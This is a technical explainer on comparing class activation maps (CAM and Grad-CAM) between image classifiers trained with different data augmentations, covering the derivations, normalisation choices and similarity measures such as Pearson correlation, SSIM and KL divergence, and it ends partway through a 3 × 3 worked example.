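# Comparing class activation maps across image classifiers trained with different data augmentation

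## Image classifiers, data augmentation and class activation maps

An image classifier is a neural network that sorts pictures into classes such as "cat" and "dog". A class activation map (CAM) is a coarse heatmap, computed from the network's internal values, that shows how much each location in a picture contributed to the classifier's score for one class. People who train classifiers routinely alter the training pictures by cropping them, blurring them or pasting a piece of one into another. This is called data augmentation. It usually makes the classifier more accurate, but its other effects are much less clear. One way to study them is to train two classifiers that differ only in their augmentation and compare their CAMs for the same test picture.

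### From pixels to probabilities

A colour image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, measures 32 × 32 pixels and so contains 3,072 numbers. A convolutional neural network processes these numbers in layers, each with a set of small grids of weights called kernels. The network slides each kernel across the image, and at each position it multiplies the kernel's weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid, called a feature map, with high values where the image resembles the kernel's pattern. A layer with hundreds of kernels produces hundreds of feature maps, or channels, and the next layer applies its own kernels to all of them.

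Two simpler operations sit between the convolutions. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) replaces every negative number with zero. Pooling merges neighbouring cells into one, keeping the largest value or the average, so the grid shrinks. Late feature maps therefore respond to larger patterns, such as parts of objects, but on a much coarser grid. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced CAMs using networks that each had 1,024 final feature maps, 13 or 14 cells on a side.

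In the simplest design, the network then averages each feature map over all its cells. This step, global average pooling, leaves one number $F_k$ for each channel $k$. A last linear layer multiplies each of these by a learned weight and adds up the results:

$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c F_k$$

Here $w_k^c$ is the weight that connects channel $k$ to class $c$, and $S_c$ is the logit, the network's raw score for that class. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

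$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_d e^{S_d}}$$

The weights start as random numbers. During training, the network receives labelled pictures, and an algorithm adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that raises the probability of the right label. The algorithm uses gradients to find that direction. The gradient of an output with respect to a number inside the network is the rate at which the output changes as that number changes.

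### Altering the training pictures

A large network can do well on its training pictures by memorising them, and augmentation makes that harder. In *mixup*, Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017) describe the usual practice. Someone who knows the data defines a neighbourhood around each training picture (its mirror image, slight rotations, mild rescalings), and the network trains on samples from that neighbourhood under the original label. A model's augmentation regime is the full set of alterations used in its training. The baseline model is trained without the augmentation under study but may still use others. Many ImageNet baselines, for example, include random crops and flips.

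*A Survey of Mix-based Data Augmentation* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes methods that transform a single example and keep its label from methods that combine several examples and their labels. The table lists the alterations relevant to this report.

| Augmentation | Change to the picture | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | Cut out a random window and enlarge it to full size | Unchanged |
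| Affine transform | Rotate, shift, scale or shear | Unchanged |
| Elastic transform | Displace pixels by small amounts, as if on a rubber sheet | Unchanged |
| Colour jitter | Vary brightness, contrast, saturation and hue at random | Unchanged |
| Equalisation | Spread out the range of values in each colour channel | Unchanged |
| Gaussian blur | Average each pixel with its neighbours | Unchanged |
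| Cutout | Blank out a square at a random position | Unchanged |
| PixMix | Blend in fractals and other patterned images | Unchanged |
| Mixup | Blend two training pictures over their whole area | Mixed |
| CutMix | Paste a random rectangle from one training picture into another | Mixed |
| SaliencyMix | Paste a rectangle from a conspicuous part of one picture into another | Mixed |

DeVries and Taylor (2017) introduced cutout in *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout*, using a 16 × 16 square on CIFAR-10. They wanted networks to draw on the whole picture instead of a few key features. Their first version targeted those features by taking each picture's most active feature map from the previous pass through the data, enlarging it, and masking the picture wherever the map exceeded its mean. Masking random squares worked just as well, so they dropped the targeting.

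Mixup takes two training pictures $x_i$ and $x_j$, with labels $y_i$ and $y_j$, and blends both in the same proportion:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

The training code draws each $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1, from a Beta distribution. Yun, Han and colleagues (2019) introduced CutMix, which uses the same label formula but keeps the pictures sharp. It replaces a rectangle in one picture with a patch from another. The rectangle's sides are $\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ times those of the picture, so the patch covers a share $1-\lambda$ of the area. A dog picture with a cat patch over 40 per cent of it gets the label 0.6 dog, 0.4 cat.

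Uddin, Monira and colleagues (2020) point out in *SaliencyMix* that a random patch from a cat picture may contain no cat. The label still includes the cat class, so the network may learn to associate the background with cats. They instead take the patch from around the most conspicuous pixel, which they find with a visual saliency detector, an algorithm that estimates what would draw a human eye. The detector's output is also called a "saliency map", but it is computed without the classifier and is not a class activation map.

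PixMix mixes pictures but not labels. *PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021) blends each training picture, in up to four rounds, with altered copies of itself or with images from a set of 14,230 fractals and 4,700 feature visualisations (synthetic pictures that strongly activate some unit in a network). The fractals and feature visualisations belong to no class, so the training picture keeps its original label. *An Approach Based on Class Activation Maps* (Dorneles, Garcia and Carbonera, 2025) includes a "CutMix" that pastes in the patch but keeps the first picture's label, so a finding about this version may not apply to the original CutMix.

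### The original class activation map

The first kind of CAM follows from the arithmetic of the last two steps of the network. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of feature map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, and $Z$ for the number of cells in the grid. Global average pooling gives $F_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$. Put that into the formula for the logit and swap the order of the sums:

$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\;\sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}$$

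The inner sum on the right has one value for each cell. That is the class activation map:

$$M_c(i,j) = \sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}$$

The logit is the average of the map, so cells with positive values raise it and cells with negative values lower it. Zhou and colleagues write the pooling step as a sum, which changes only the constant $Z$, and set the linear layer's bias (a fixed amount added to each logit) to zero. They enlarge the map to the size of the picture.

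The derivation needs a network that ends in global average pooling and a single linear layer. Many networks of the time ended in several fully connected layers instead. Zhou and colleagues had to replace those layers and retrain the networks, which in most cases lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points.

### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed that restriction. Where the original method reads the channel weights off the last layer, Grad-CAM computes them from gradients. For each channel, it averages the gradient of the logit over all the cells of the feature map:

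$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero:

$$L_c(i,j) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

Selvaraju and colleagues used the ReLU because they wanted only the evidence in favour of the class and thought that negative cells probably belonged to other objects in the picture. When they used the maps to draw boxes around objects, leaving out the ReLU raised the error rate from 59.65 to 74.98 per cent.

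For a network that does end in global average pooling and one linear layer, the two methods agree. The logit is then $S_c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w_k^c \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$, so its gradient with respect to any cell of channel $k$ is $w_k^c/Z$. The average of $Z$ identical values is the same value, which gives $\alpha_k^c = w_k^c/Z$ and therefore

$$L_c(i,j) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(M_c(i,j)\big)$$

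Rescaling the map for display removes the factor $1/Z$, so the ReLU is the only lasting difference. ResNet-50, which is common in this literature, ends this way. In a network with more layers after the feature maps, the gradients vary from image to image, and $\alpha_k^c$ is only a local, linear approximation to what those layers do.

Selvaraju and colleagues also multiply the enlarged map, pixel by pixel, by a more detailed gradient image, and call the product Guided Grad-CAM. Dorneles and colleagues mistakenly describe this multiplication as the step that enlarges an ordinary Grad-CAM map to full size, which is done by plain interpolation.

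### A worked example

Suppose a tiny network has two channels on a 2 × 2 grid and two classes. The cat weights are 2 and −1, and the dog weights are −1 and 1. For some picture the feature maps are

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both average to 1. The cat logit is 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1, the dog logit is −1 + 1 = 0, and softmax gives the cat a probability of about 73 per cent. The CAM for "cat" is twice the first feature map minus the second:

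$$M_{\text{cat}} = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 1 \\ -1 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its four cells average to 1, which is the cat logit again. For Grad-CAM, the channel weights are 2/4 = 0.5 and −1/4 = −0.25. The weighted sum is a quarter of the matrix above, and after the ReLU it reads

$$L_{\text{cat}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0.25 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Now take a second network with the same final weights but a different training history, so that the same picture produces different feature maps:

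$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

These also average to 1, so the logits and the 73 per cent are the same, and the predictions alone can't distinguish the two networks. But the Grad-CAM map now has its 1.5 in the bottom right corner and zeros along the top.

### Two maps, one number

Papers on this subject often say figuratively that a network "attends to" or "looks at" part of a picture. Some networks contain an attention mechanism, which computes how much weight each part of the input gets, but a class activation map does not need one. Selvaraju and colleagues made maps for a captioning network with no explicit attention mechanism, and the maps still highlighted the kites and people mentioned in the caption. A high value in a map means that the features at that location, multiplied by their weights, raised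 the class score. The map's faithfulness, or how well it reflects what the output depends on, needs a separate argument.

Two models trained with different data augmentation each produce a class activation map for the same test image, and a formula reduces the pair of maps to a single number for how alike they are. Does that number show what the augmentation changed?

Dorneles and colleagues set out a general procedure for such comparisons, and they want the number because the usual alternatives are inadequate. One alternative is accuracy, but models with the same accuracy can be quite different. Hendrycks and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The networks trained with Cutout and PixMix had the same error on clean test pictures, 22.6 per cent, but on pictures corrupted by fog, snow, motion blur and similar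 effects, the mean corruption error was 76.9 for Cutout and 65.8 for PixMix. Similarly, *Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation on Interpretability of Neural Networks* (Won, Bae and Kim, 2023) lists ImageNet accuracies of 77.42 per cent for Mixup and 77.40 per cent for PixMix, although only Mixup mixes labels.

Maps can sometimes show a difference between two networks that both give the correct answer. Selvaraju and colleagues trained one network to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search, where 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. They trained a second on a more balanced set. Both networks classified one nurse correctly, but the first network's map was high on the face and the second's on the short sleeves. The training sets differed in the choice of pictures, not in augmentation, but comparing maps across augmentations might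 reveal the same kind of difference.

The other alternative is to judge the heatmaps by eye, which is easy to do badly. Yun and colleagues show CAMs for Mixup, Cutout and CutMix side by side and conclude that Cutout makes a model focus on less distinctive parts of a dog, such as its belly. But all of those maps come from one ordinary ResNet-50 given the altered pictures as input. They show how a fixed network responds to a dog with a square missing, which is no evidence about what a network learns from training on such pictures.

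Even a well-designed comparison by eye soon becomes impractical. Dorneles and colleagues trained 21 augmented models, three for each of seven augmentations, and compared each with a baseline on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, which gives 210,000 pairs of maps. At five seconds a pair, a person would need about 290 hours to look through them once.

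## Choices that make two maps comparable

Before scoring 210,000 pairs of maps, someone has to choose which class each map explains, which layer it comes from, how to handle its negative values and how to rescale it. Each choice can create or hide a difference between two models. Software libraries have defaults for most of these choices, so it is easy to make them without noticing.

### Which class to explain

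If both models predict "cat" for a picture of a cat, both maps can explain the score for "cat". Choosing which class to explain is harder when one model predicts "cat" and the other "dog".

Dorneles and colleagues compute each model's map for the class it predicted, because they want to study the decisions the models actually make, including mistakes. They also note that using the true class makes differences between two maps easier to interpret, since both maps then concern the same class. They leave open which choice is better. In *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) use the true class because they want to measure how well a map locates an object, whether or not the model classified it correctly.

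The tiny network from the worked example shows how predicted classes can mislead. Its cat map was positive only along the top row. The same feature maps give this map for "dog":

$$M_{\text{dog}} = -A^1 + A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} -3 & 0 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

A copy of the network with a bias that adds 1.1 to the dog logit predicts "dog", by 1.1 to 1. It has the same feature maps and weights as the original, so its map for any given class is also the same. But the two networks' predicted-class maps would not overlap at all after the ReLU.

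In real networks, maps of the same picture for different classes often look alike. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, made maps for each picture's two highest-scoring classes, measured what share of the top 5 per cent of pixels the two maps had in common, and tested whether the median share was below half. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, it was significantly below half with DenseNet-201 but not with ResNet-50, VGG-19 or ConvNeXt-Large. So when two models disagree about a picture, similar maps are weak evidence that they use the picture in the same way.

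Using the true class also has drawbacks. It requires labels, and when a model is wrong, the map explains the score of a class the model did not predict. The baseline ResNet-50 that Won and colleagues test classifies 76.32 per cent of ImageNet pictures correctly, so the predicted and true classes differ on almost one in four.

A third option is to fix the class in advance, for instance by using the baseline's prediction for both models. This needs no labels, but it favours the baseline, since the augmented model may give that class a very low score. Fixing a single class for the whole test set, say "dog", suits a narrow question about dogs, but most of the pictures will contain no dog.

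Won and colleagues avoid the problem in their object-localisation test by using only correctly classified pictures with a score above 0.6. That leaves out the pictures on which augmentation changed the answer, which may be the most interesting. A fixed cutoff can also admit different pictures for a less confident model. Dorneles and colleagues instead split their results by whether both models, one or neither was right, and found no clear pattern. Both maps are certain to explain the same class only when both models are right, because two models can be wrong in different ways. Splitting the pictures by whether the two predictions match would be more direct.

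### Layer and resolution

ResNet-50 turns a 224 × 224 picture into a final grid of 7 × 7 cells. The enlarged map has 50,176 pixels, all interpolated from 49 values. A statistical test that treats the pixels as independent therefore has 1,024 times too many observations, and its standard error is too small by a factor of 32. The 49 values are not independent either, because neighbouring cells respond to overlapping parts of the picture, so it is better to use the number of pictures as the sample size.

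The coarse grid matters most for measures that use only the map's highest values. Dorneles and colleagues compare the highest 20, 10 and 5 per cent of pixels, which cover about 10, 5 and 2.5 cells on a 7 × 7 grid. Moving a peak by one cell can therefore remove much of the overlap at the 5 per cent threshold. They also enlarge small CIFAR-10 images to 224 × 224 pixels, which adds no detail.

A larger input gives a finer grid. In *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026) get a 14 × 14 grid from ResNet-50 with 448 × 448 images. An earlier layer also gives a finer grid, but its features are simpler. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) notes that maps from deeper layers look smoother, as expected from their smaller grids. Smoothness alone therefore doesn't show what a model learned.

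"The last convolutional layer" can be a poor description of where a map comes from. In DenseNet-201, Williamson and colleagues first used the final convolution, and Grad-CAM gave clearly different maps for the top two classes. When they used the normalisation layer just before pooling instead, the result reversed for Grad-CAM and three of the five other methods they tested. They attribute the first result to sparse, selective features, since fewer than 20 channels were active per class. But DenseNet joins the outputs of many layers, and its final convolution supplies only 32 of the 1,920 channels that reach the classifier, so a map from that layer leaves out most of the classifier's input.

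The wrong layer can even produce an empty map. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) point out that the final patch grid in a standard vision transformer (a network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches) receives no gradient, because the classifier uses only a separate summary token. They therefore take the map from slightly earlier in the network. They also fix one layer for each architecture instead of searching for one, which is a good rule here too, because someone who tries several layers can usually find one where two models look different.

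### Negative values and all-zero maps

Grad-CAM's ReLU removes evidence against the class. Stefani and colleagues drop negative values because they compare maps with records of where people looked, which have no negative values. This reason does not apply when comparing two models, since both have negative evidence. An augmentation that taught a model to count water as evidence against "cat" could leave the positive part of the map unchanged.

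There are other ways to treat negative values. Nishankar and colleagues take absolute values before rescaling, which changes nothing in a Grad-CAM map but can badly distort a signed one. The cat map from the worked example had the values 6, 1, −1 and −2:

| Treatment before min–max normalisation | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the signs | 1 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0 |
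| Set negative values to zero | 1 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| Take absolute values | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

With absolute values, the cell with the strongest evidence against "cat" becomes the second most important cell in its favour.

The order in which the ReLU and the enlargement are applied also affects the map. Suppose two neighbouring cells have the values 1 and −1. If the ReLU comes first, the enlarged map falls from 1 to 0 and stays positive until the centre of the second cell. If the enlargement comes first, the map reaches zero halfway between the two centres. Selvaraju and colleagues apply the ReLU to the coarse map, while Stefani and colleagues list the enlargement first.

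The choice of normalisation can determine whether an effect appears. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) uses attribution scores from four CLIP models (networks trained on pictures and captions) to predict where people look. With unnormalised scores, no effect appeared. In the same four models, setting negative scores to zero produced a consistent effect in all of them, and softmax produced it in two.

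The ReLU sometimes sets the whole map to zero. In networks where the logit is the average of the map plus any bias, this can happen only for classes whose logit, excluding the bias, is zero or below. All-zero maps are therefore more likely when the target is a true class that the model missed or a fixed class that is absent from the picture. A predicted class can also have an all-zero map, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. In networks with more layers after the feature maps, even a class with a positive logit can have an all-zero map.

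Min–max normalisation divides zero by zero on an all-zero map. Stefani and colleagues define 0/0 as 0, which leaves the map empty. *ConEx* (2026) adds a small constant to the denominator. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), which tests whether maps of mammograms highlight the lesion, mixes in 1 per cent of a uniform map so that its score stays finite when the original map gives the lesion no weight. These methods prevent a crash, but the comparison can still go wrong. Two all-zero maps have an average difference of 0, so they count as a perfect match, but their correlation is undefined. If one augmentation regime produces more all-zero maps, deleting them changes which pictures the average covers.

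### Why raw maps have different scales

The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the label. An ordinary label puts all the probability on one class, which no finite logits can match, so training keeps increasing the gap between the correct logit and the others. With a CutMix label of 0.6 cat and 0.4 dog, the probabilities match the label when the cat logit exceeds the dog logit by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

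Label smoothing, which moves a little of every label to the other classes, has a similar effect. With ten classes and a tenth of the label spread evenly over all of them, the correct class gets 0.91 and each of the others gets 0.01. The loss is then lowest when the correct class's logit is ln 91, or about 4.5, above each of the others.

These gaps are optimal for training examples, but the effect on ordinary test images is less direct. Won and colleagues cite earlier studies in which Mixup, CutMix and Cutout each brought a network's confidence closer to its accuracy. Cutout doesn't change labels, so label mixing cannot be the only cause of this improvement.

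A CAM scales with the logit. Halving every weight in the last layer halves each logit and each map value, so the raw maps differ even though the predicted class and the pattern of the map stay the same.

Maps from two models are harder to compare if they use the gradient of the probability instead of the logit. With two classes, the gradient of the probability $P$ is $P(1-P)$ times the gradient of the difference between the logits. That factor is 0.21 for a model that is 70 per cent sure and 0.0099 for one that is 99 per cent sure, so this factor alone makes the more confident model's map about 21 times fainter. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* uses the gradient of the logit, as Grad-CAM's original definition does.

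### What each normalisation keeps

The table shows two tiny maps under five kinds of rescaling. Map A is almost flat, with values 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. Map B has values 0, 5 and 10.

| Method | Map A | Map B | Keeps | Loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min–max | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0, 0.5, 1 | Order and relative spacing | Strength, contrast and the zero point |
| Division by the maximum | 0.96, 0.98, 1 | 0, 0.5, 1 | Zero point and ratios | Strength |
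| Division by the sum | 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 0, 0.33, 0.67 | Zero point and ratios | Strength, and the height of the peak |
| Ranks | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | Order | Everything else |
| Division by a shared reference of 10 | 0.05, 0.051, 0.052 | 0, 0.5, 1 | Strength, zero point and ratios | Nothing, unless a cap cuts off high values |

Min–max scaling can make a nearly flat map look identical to one with strong peaks. This is less common with Grad-CAM because the ReLU usually leaves at least one cell at zero, so min–max scaling is the same as dividing by the maximum. The risk is greatest for maps that are positive everywhere and for signed maps.

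Dividing a non-negative map by its sum turns its values into shares of a total, which is useful for formulas that compare probability distributions. But it can create differences where the raw maps agree. If one model's map is (10, 0, 0) and another's is (10, 10, 0), the first cell becomes 1 in one map and 0.5 in the other, although its raw value is the same in both. For a signed CAM, the sum is proportional to the logit, so dividing by it fails when the logit is near zero.

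Ranking the cells in each map by value limits the effect of outliers and removes the effect of scale. However, a difference of 0.001 between two unimportant background cells can then count for as much as a large difference near the peak.

Percentile clipping replaces extreme values with less extreme ones. One version subtracts the minimum and divides by the 90th percentile, so that a few very high cells don't compress the rest into a narrow range. This keeps differences in the middle of the range. If it also caps the result at 1, it loses differences among the top tenth of cells, which are often the ones of interest.

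The per-map methods all discard information about strength, so a picture with faint evidence for "cat" looks like one with overwhelming evidence. *ConEx*, which makes maps for concepts instead of classes, divides by the same reference value for every picture and caps the result at 1. To adapt this for augmentation studies, one could divide all of a model's maps by that model's average peak over the test set. That would remove the overall difference in scale between regimes and keep the differences between pictures.

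### Normalisation can reverse a result

The best evidence on these choices comes from weakly supervised object localisation, in which a network trained only on class labels is used to locate the object in an image. The usual method normalises the map, keeps the cells above a threshold and draws a box around them.

*Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Kim, Choe and colleagues, 2021) tested six training methods with four normalisations. Two of the methods, CutMix and Hide-and-Seek (which hides random squares of the picture), are augmentations. The table gives their percentage box accuracy on CUB, a collection of bird photographs, averaged over three network designs.

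| Normalisation | Plain training | Hide-and-Seek | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min–max | 61.13 | 60.58 | 60.83 |
| Division by the maximum | 62.37 | 65.37 | 64.14 |
| 90th percentile as the top | 60.23 | 58.09 | 59.90 |
| Chosen percentile as the bottom | 64.29 | 67.85 | 66.80 |

Both augmentations look slightly harmful under min–max normalisation and clearly helpful when the maps are divided by their maximum. Normalisation comes after training, so it cannot have changed what the networks learned. On ImageNet, the three kinds of training stay within half a point of each other whichever method Kim and colleagues use, so the effect also depends on the images.

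They trace the problem to unusually low cells. Under min–max, a cell with no evidence either way gets the value −min/(max − min). In a map that runs from −0.1 to 0.4, that value is 0.2. If a single cell drops to −0.4, that value rises to 0.5 and the whole background brightens. For a VGG-16 network trained with Hide-and-Seek, min–max failed on almost every bird picture with a raw minimum below −0.07.

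For a single image, min–max normalization and division by the maximum give the same set of possible boxes as the threshold varies, because the two normalized maps differ only by a shift and a scale factor. They give different results on a test set because the same threshold applies to every image.

The last row of the table is the method that Kim and colleagues propose, which subtracts a chosen percentile instead of the minimum and then divides by the new maximum. Using images with marked boxes, they found that the best percentile on CUB was between the 45th and 60th. Discarding about half the map may be sensible for drawing a box around a bird, but it is much harder to justify for comparing all the evidence two models use.

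The choice of threshold also affects the comparison. Choe and colleagues found that Hide-and-Seek spreads high values over more of the object, which can look like an improvement at a fixed threshold. When each method used its best threshold, the boxes were about equally good. CutMix beat plain training by only 0.1 percentage points on average across three datasets and three network designs.

They also found that the CutMix paper describes dividing the map by its maximum and applying a threshold of 0.15, while its code uses min–max normalization with the same threshold. For a map ranging from −0.1 to 0.4, the paper's rule keeps cells above 0.06. The code's rule keeps cells above −0.025, including some with negative values, which are evidence against the class.

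Choe and colleagues recommend measures that do not depend on one fixed threshold, and they use min–max normalisation throughout. Kim and colleagues later showed that avoiding a fixed threshold is not enough, since their scores also use the best threshold and their order still changes with the normalisation. The best threshold is also hard to find without marked objects. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues, 2024) reports a significant drop in performance when researchers choose models and thresholds without marked objects.

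Thresholding can also hide a difference between maps. Won and colleagues point out that two maps with the same outline produce the same box, even if one is highest on the object and the other on the background around it. When comparing models, it is usually better to keep the full map or show the result over a range of thresholds.

### Settings to report

Every comparison should state:

- the target class, whether the map explains its logit or its probability, and how often the two models' predictions differ;
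- the exact layer, its grid size and the method of enlargement;
- the treatment of negative values, and whether it comes before or after enlargement;
- the number of all-zero maps from each model and what happened to them;
- the normalisation formula as the code applies it, with the typical raw minimum and maximum for each model;
- any threshold or percentile, and the data used to choose it;
- any rule for leaving pictures out.

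## Measures of similarity between two maps

*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists about a dozen formulas for comparing two attribution maps. The ten below are common, and some give very different values for the same pair of maps.

### Ten formulas

Let $P_i$ and $Q_i$ be the values of two maps at cell $i$ of a grid with $N$ cells. The simplest approach is to subtract one map from the other and average the result, either as absolute differences or as squares:

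$$\mathrm{MAD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |P_i - Q_i|, \qquad \mathrm{MSD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (P_i - Q_i)^2$$

The mean absolute difference treats one cell that differs by 1 the same as ten cells that differ by 0.1. The mean squared difference gives the single large difference ten times as much weight. Both averages include the background, so a small value is hard to interpret. For example, if two 7 × 7 maps each have a single cell at 1, in different places, and zeros elsewhere, their active regions don't overlap at all, but their mean absolute difference is only 2/49, or about 0.04.

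Pearson correlation measures whether the two maps rise and fall together. It divides their covariance by the product of their standard deviations:

$$r = \frac{\sigma_{PQ}}{\sigma_P\,\sigma_Q}$$

Pearson correlation is 1 if multiplying every cell value in one map by a positive constant and adding a constant gives the other map, −1 if the multiplier is negative, and 0 if the maps have no linear relation. Spearman correlation applies the same calculation to ranks, where the lowest cell gets 1, the next gets 2, and tied cells share the average of their ranks. It equals 1 whenever both maps put the cells in the same order.

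Cosine similarity treats each map as a long vector and measures the angle between the two:

$$\cos(P,Q) = \frac{\sum_i P_i Q_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i P_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i Q_i^2}}$$

Cosine similarity is Pearson correlation without subtracting each map's mean. *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) uses it to measure how much perturbing an image changes its attribution map.

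Top-k overlap ignores everything except the highest cells. If $T_P$ and $T_Q$ are the sets of cells in the top k per cent of each map, then

$$O_k = \frac{|T_P \cap T_Q|}{|T_P \cup T_Q|}$$

Intersection over union runs from 0 (no shared cells) to 1 (the same cells), but some papers measure overlap differently. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) divides the number of shared cells by the size of one set instead of the union, so two maps that share half of their top cells score 0.5 instead of 0.33. *Robustness of Visual Explanations to Common Data Augmentation Methods* (Tětková and Hansen) uses the intersection of the 1,000 highest pixels in each map, about 2 per cent of a 224 × 224 picture.

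The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the maps inside a small window, slides the window across the grid and averages the results over the set of windows $W$:

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{w \in W} \frac{(2\mu_P\mu_Q + C_1)(2\sigma_{PQ} + C_2)}{(\mu_P^2 + \mu_Q^2 + C_1)(\sigma_P^2 + \sigma_Q^2 + C_2)}$$

The means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{PQ}$ are computed within the window. SSIM lies between −1 and 1, is symmetric in the two maps, and reaches 1 only if they match in every window (*A Family of Divergence Measures for Evaluating the Reconstruction Quality*, 2026). Apart from the small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$, the value in one window is the Pearson correlation multiplied by a penalty for different means and another for different variances.

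The last three measures treat each map as a distribution of a fixed total. Divide each non-negative map by its sum, and call the results $p$ and $q$. Histogram intersection adds up what they share:

$$\mathrm{HI} = \sum_i \min(p_i, q_i)$$

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how poorly $q$ stands in for $p$:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$ compares two maps $p$ and $q$, each scaled to sum to 1. It is 0 for identical maps and has no upper limit. Swapping the maps usually changes the value, and the divergence is infinite if $q$ is zero in any cell where $p$ is not.

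Earth mover's distance imagines $p$ as piles of earth and finds the cheapest way to rearrange them into $q$. If $f_{ij}$ is the amount moved from cell $i$ to cell $j$ and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them, then

$$\mathrm{EMD} = \min_{f \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}\,d_{ij}, \qquad \sum_j f_{ij} = p_i, \quad \sum_i f_{ij} = q_j$$

Some of these formulas are closely related. Histogram intersection is 1 minus half the total absolute difference between $p$ and $q$. If both maps have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the mean squared difference is $2 - 2r$, so reporting it alongside the Pearson correlation $r$ adds no information.

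### What each measure needs and ignores

| Measure | Range | Identical maps | Preparation | Changes to either map that have no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute difference | 0 to 1, for maps between 0 and 1 | 0 | A common scale | None |
| Mean squared difference | 0 to 1, for maps between 0 and 1 | 0 | A common scale | None |
| Pearson | −1 to 1 | 1 | None | Adding a constant; multiplying by a positive number |
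| Spearman | −1 to 1 | 1 | None | Anything that keeps the order and the ties |
| Cosine | −1 to 1; 0 to 1 without negative values | 1 | None | Multiplying by a positive number |
| Top-k overlap | 0 to 1 | 1 | None, but needs a rule for ties | Anything that keeps the order and the ties |
| SSIM | −1 to 1 | 1 | A common scale that suits the constants | None |
| Histogram intersection | 0 to 1 | 1 | No negative values; division by the sum | Multiplying by a positive number |
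| KL divergence | 0 to infinity | 0 | As above, plus a rule for zeros | Multiplying by a positive number |
| Earth mover's distance | 0 to the longest distance on the grid | 0 | No negative values; division by the sum | Multiplying by a positive number |

Pearson correlation, Spearman correlation and top-k overlap do not change under min–max normalisation or division by the maximum, so a study that uses only these three measures need not choose between the two. The treatment of negative values still matters for all three, because a ReLU sets every negative value to zero and so creates ties between cells that had different values.

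Pearson correlation also ignores strength, so it would miss an augmentation that simply halved every value in a map.

### A 3 × 3 example

Map A has a sharp peak in the centre. Map B has the same peak with a much higher surround. In map C, the peak has moved one cell to the right, so part of its surround is outside the grid.

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.2 & 0 \\ 0.2 & 1 & 0.2 \\ 0 & 0.2 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.8 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 1 & 0.8 \\ 0 & 0.8 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad C = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0.2 \\ 0 & 0.2 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

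The absolute differences, row by row, are:

| Row | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 + 0.6 + 0 = 0.6 | 0 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 |
| Middle | 0.6 + 0 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.2 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.8 |
| Bottom | 0 + 0.6 + 0 = 0.6 | 0 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 |
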